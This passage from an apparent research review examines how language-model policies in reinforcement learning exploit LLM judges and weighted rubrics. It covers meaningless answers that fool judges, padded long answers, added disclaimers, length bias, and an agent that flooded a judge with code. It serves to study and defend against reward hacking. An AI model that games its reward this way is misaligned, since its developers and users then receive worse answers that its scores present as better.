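The 20,000 added negative examples account for only part of the improvement. Other researchers had already trained a judge from the same 7-billion-parameter model on the original 160,000 examples alone, and its average rate was 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the model without fine-tuning. Adding the negative examples mainly reduced the worst case, from 11.5% to 2.9%.

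They made even less difference against answers that nobody had tested before. Li and colleagues searched for new meaningless answers and counted the questions on which at least one fooled the judge. The table shows the results for the two 7-billion-parameter judges.

| Dataset | 160,000 examples | With 20,000 negative examples added |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| MATH | 10.8% | 9.6% |
| GSM8K | 9.2% | 8.9% |
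| Multi-subject RLVR | 2.5% | 2.3% |

Both judges are still far more robust than most general models, which almost always wrongly accepted at least one of the new answers. But a repaired judge's score on the original test answers overstates its safety, so the retest needs answers from a new search.

Variety in the negative examples seems to matter more than their number. When Li and colleagues repaired Omni-Judge with examples drawn at random from a pool of meaningless answers, its false-positive rate on new meaningless answers stayed at about 32%. When they spread the examples over nine classes from the same pool, the rate fell to 10%.

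The most direct way to retest a judge is to use it in a training run. When Li and colleagues trained policies with Qwen3-30B as the judge, 5 of 10 runs collapsed on MATH and 3 of 10 on GSM8K. After they repaired the judge, none of the 20 runs collapsed. *Checking the Checkers* found only seven studies that had used training runs to test a defence against exploitable false positives, and Zhao and colleagues' study of their repair was not among them.

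A judge with a low rate in a static test can also be exploited during training. General-Verifier accepted the new answers on fewer than 4% of questions in Li and colleagues' main test, but policies trained with it as the reward still exploited it. Huang and colleagues had trained with the same judge without seeing any hacking.

The retest should include ordinary answers, because a judge that rejects everything would pass the rest of the audit. In a study cited by *Checking the Checkers*, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The review recommends measuring both kinds of error on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training.

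Because an audit before training can't find every flaw, developers may also want a stronger grader to check some of the accepted responses during the run. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) tested ways to choose these responses on LeetCode programming tasks. Checking the groups with the fewest accepted responses first brought hacking close to zero within about ten steps, because false positives have the largest advantages in those groups. Checking groups in random order took about twice as many checks and still left hacking at 36% to 52% late in training.

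How the rewards were corrected mattered as much as which groups were checked. If every accepted response in a group is a hack, changing their rewards from 1 to 0 only removes the group's effect on training. Changing them to −1 reverses the advantages and trains the policy away from the exploit. When the rewards were changed only to 0, checking the groups with the fewest accepted responses worked no better than checking random ones.

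## Rewarding long answers in training

A grader can mark a short answer just by checking whether it agrees with a known solution. An explanation or a piece of medical advice has no single right wording, so the reward has to come from a judgement of the whole text. The rest of the training can stay the same, because GRPO accepts any number as a reward.

Developers produce that number in three main ways:

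- A judge gives the answer one overall score, for example from 1 to 10, with or without a reference answer.
- A judge checks the answer against a rubric, and a program adds up the weights of the points it satisfies.
- A small model, trained on ratings of earlier answers, predicts a score.

### A weighted rubric at work

The usual formula for a rubric is

reward = total weight of the satisfied points / total weight of all points.

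Gunjal, Wang and colleagues point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) that RLVR is the special case of a rubric with a single point, a correct final answer. Their rubrics have 7 to 20 points per question. An essential point has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and avoiding a named pitfall 0.9.

Suppose we mark two answers to the bridge question using a rubric with these weights. One answer makes the three key points in three true sentences. The other is the earlier 150-word answer, which wrongly says the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed because it lacked room to expand.

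| Point | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials change length with temperature | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Joints leave room for the change | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| This prevents damage | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Says how far a deck moves | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Says how traffic crosses the gap | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Mentions a problem with upkeep | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Gives a particular bridge as an example | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
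| Reward | 3.9 | 2.7/3.9 = 0.69 | 3.9/3.9 = 1.00 |

The long answer gets the higher reward although it is the only one with an error. The false sentence earns 0.3 points because it names a bridge. If the long answer omitted the statement that the joints leave room for movement, it would still score 2.9/3.9 = 0.74, which is higher than the short answer's score.

Adding a pitfall point for avoiding false statements narrows the gap, but the long answer still scores higher. The short answer would score 3.6/4.8 = 0.75, and the long one 3.9/4.8 = 0.81 even if the judge caught its error.

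The size of the gap between scores also makes no difference in GRPO. If four of eight answers score 0.81 and the other four 0.75, their advantages are +0.94 and −0.94, the same as if four were right and four wrong. Training would therefore push the policy away from the short, accurate answer as strongly as from a wrong one.

### Gains over an overall score

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Other OpenAI models wrote the rubrics from reference answers. Compared with an overall score given without a reference, the best rubric method improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond. (These are relative gains, not percentage points.)

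In that method, the judge read the rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than a weighted sum of points. Using the same list of general points for every question worked less well than writing a rubric for each one.

A smaller experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The policies trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and were tested on 1,000 others.

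| What the judge received in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 23.9% |
| Also a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The reference answer alone produced 7.8 of the 12 points gained. A rubric is therefore most clearly worth using when it draws on a good reference.

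For the main HealthBench result, GPT-4o-mini marked both the training answers and the benchmark answers, so a policy that had learned to exploit that judge would also have scored higher on the benchmark. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because its questions are multiple choice, but the gain there was much smaller.

### Points that policies exploited

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used separate judges for training and testing. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. For testing, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the model's answers against the same rubrics every 25 training steps.

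At each check, the researchers took the rubric points that the training judge had newly accepted and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. The same pattern appeared on HealthBench, which GPT-4.1 marked. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept nearly all of its gain. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited GPT-4o-mini just as much.

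On a separate set of answers marked by experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel's members did. The panel may therefore have been wrong to reject some of the points that GPT-OSS-120B accepted.

The wrongly accepted points, 53,447 in all, fell into three groups of similar size:

- The point had several parts and the answer covered only some of them (36.0%).
- The answer never stated what the point required, and the judge inferred it or overlooked a missing reason or qualification (34.6%).
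- The answer was on the right topic or mentioned a related idea, but did not make the specific claim (29.4%).

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but both models' errors were split between the groups in nearly the same proportions. Language models sorted the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, the first group suggests that splitting any point that contains "and" into two would be an easy improvement.

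### Correct marks for worse answers

Even a better judge can't penalise faults that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model's medical answers with those of the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

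The instructions for the comparison without a rubric partly explain the size of this reversal, because they required the panel to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but a different prompt might have produced a smaller gap. On HealthBench questions, the trained policy's overall quality fell by 0.24, compared with 1.02 on the main set.

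The likely cause is the same as in the bridge example. Points that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, and points about correctness or things to avoid carried 8.6%. During training, the share of content points satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for correctness and things to avoid fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share rose most for safety disclaimers, which are very easy to add, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

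Answers that satisfied more of the first kind of point also contained more false claims, but the proportion of their claims that were false was no higher. These answers were longer, and each extra claim could be wrong. These are correlations, and the researchers ran each setting only once.

Using the stronger judge cut the fall in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science. The researchers also found a way to tell when to stop training without paying for a panel. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program measures how much less probable the same answers are without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers unprompted. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the training reward peaked at or near the end. Neither the stronger judge nor this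 stopping method adds the missing points to the rubric.

### Changing the sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that adding up points is a large part of the problem. After Qwen3-4B was trained on summed medical rubrics, its score for covering HealthBench's points rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria by physicians, which test whether the answer makes the right decision for the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria.

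Cutting the answers by 42% left the second score unchanged, so length alone did not explain the fall. Grouping the same points, and counting a group only if all its points held, recovered about a third of the loss. The full method also cancels a group's credit if the answer has a serious failure, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the second score to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0, both better than with a plain sum, but the second score was still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

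The same paper describes a quick test to run before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recalculated the reward. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. From these results, a developer could expect training to make the model add names and neglect the advice.

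The harm varies by subject. Two judges without a rubric both strongly preferred the trained policy on writing tasks, but they disagreed completely on science.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignore a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step. They mark all answers in a group on the same criteria, so the rewards remain comparable. Late in training, a stronger judge's scores were up to 3 points higher on medical questions and up to 7 points higher on science than when training used the full rubric. Dropping criteria slowed the decline in scores but did not stop it. In the science run with the largest gain, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 with the full rubric.

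Other work tries to find or remove the flaws directly. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge to detect when a policy starts to exploit them. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs rubrics before training begins.

### A reward that favoured length

Small scoring models need much less compute than judges, but they can have strong biases of their own. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, University of Maryland, 2025) compares four rewards for questions and instructions that call for long answers. The team's own scorer, PrefBERT, has 150 million parameters. It reads a reference answer and a response together and predicts a rating from 0 to 1. The team trained it on about 19,000 rated answers, after converting the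 ratings from a scale of 1 to 5.

The main alternative to it, GRM-Llama-3B, is 20 times larger, was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and is not given a reference answer. The other two rewards were ROUGE-L and BERTScore. GPT-4 rated answers from the models trained with each reward on a scale of 1 to 5, and four of the paper's authors did the same for a sample of 150 prompts.

| Reward used to train Qwen2.5-3B | Words per answer | GPT-4's rating | People's rating |
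|---|---|---|---|
| None | 194 | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-L | 182 | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| BERTScore | 180 | 3.49 | 3.23 |
| GRM-Llama-3B | 710 | 3.99 | 2.55 |
| PrefBERT | 258 | 3.98 | 3.36 |

GRM-Llama-3B's reward rose with length, and by step 60 the policy was filling the 1,024-token limit. *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, an earlier draft of the same work by Liang, Li and colleagues, reports that this policy wrote around 700 words when asked for fewer than 100, and that some of its summaries were longer than the text they summarized.

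GPT-4 rated this policy as highly as the one trained on PrefBERT, but people rated it below the untrained model. GPT-4 apparently had the same bias towards length as the reward, so its ratings could not reveal the problem.

The evidence for PrefBERT is weaker than the evidence against GRM-Llama-3B. On average, people rated the policy trained with PrefBERT only 0.05 higher than the one trained with ROUGE-L. The published average for PrefBERT's policy also seems to contain an error, since it is 3.36 overall but at least 3.5 on each of the three sets of prompts. PrefBERT's policy had a clearer lead in the share of answers rated 4 or 5, with 51% compared with 42% for ROUGE-L's and 38% for the untrained model.

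### Ending a long task with a short answer

Developers can avoid much of this by rewriting a long task so that it ends in something a program can check. *Gaia2* does this for agents that work on a simulated phone with email, a calendar and other apps. In one search task, the agent must find the city where most of the user's friends live, giving the first city alphabetically if there is a tie. The agent may have to read hundreds of contacts and messages, but the reward depends only on its final answer.

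For tasks that change something, such as sending an email, the grader checks each change. It compares fixed details like an email's ID exactly and uses a judge only for free text. On 450 runs that people had labelled, 99% of the runs it accepted were correct, compared with 53% of those a judge alone accepted.

Even when the expected answer is short, an agent can exploit the reward if a judge reads whatever it sends. The agent mentioned earlier overwhelmed the judge with code on the search tasks, where only the final message was graded, until a style check stopped it. A separate answer field, with a length limit and exact match where possible, should make this much harder.

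When training rewards only a short answer, the rest of the response earns nothing. Gunjal and colleagues use a question about whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and why. The reference answer is one sentence that names ethanol. In the rubric, that conclusion is worth 5 of the 24 positive points, and the rest are for explaining polarity, the chemistry of the three substances and so on. If only the conclusion were rewarded, a policy that guessed would get full marks half the time. Similarly, marking only a yes-or-no answer on whether a baby with a fever needs emergency care would reward the right decision, but not telling the parents clearly or explaining what to do on the way.

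Recasting therefore suits tasks where the user wants a result that is hard to guess, such as a search or a calculation. It suits advice and teaching much less, because there the user wants the text itself. Developers can also combine the two methods. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites work that used checkable answers for closed questions and rubrics for open ones, and did better than with either reward alone. Within a single task, a program could check the conclusion first and let the rubric add points only if it is right. A policy could not then make up for a wrong conclusion with extra detail, although it could still pad an answer whose conclusion is right.
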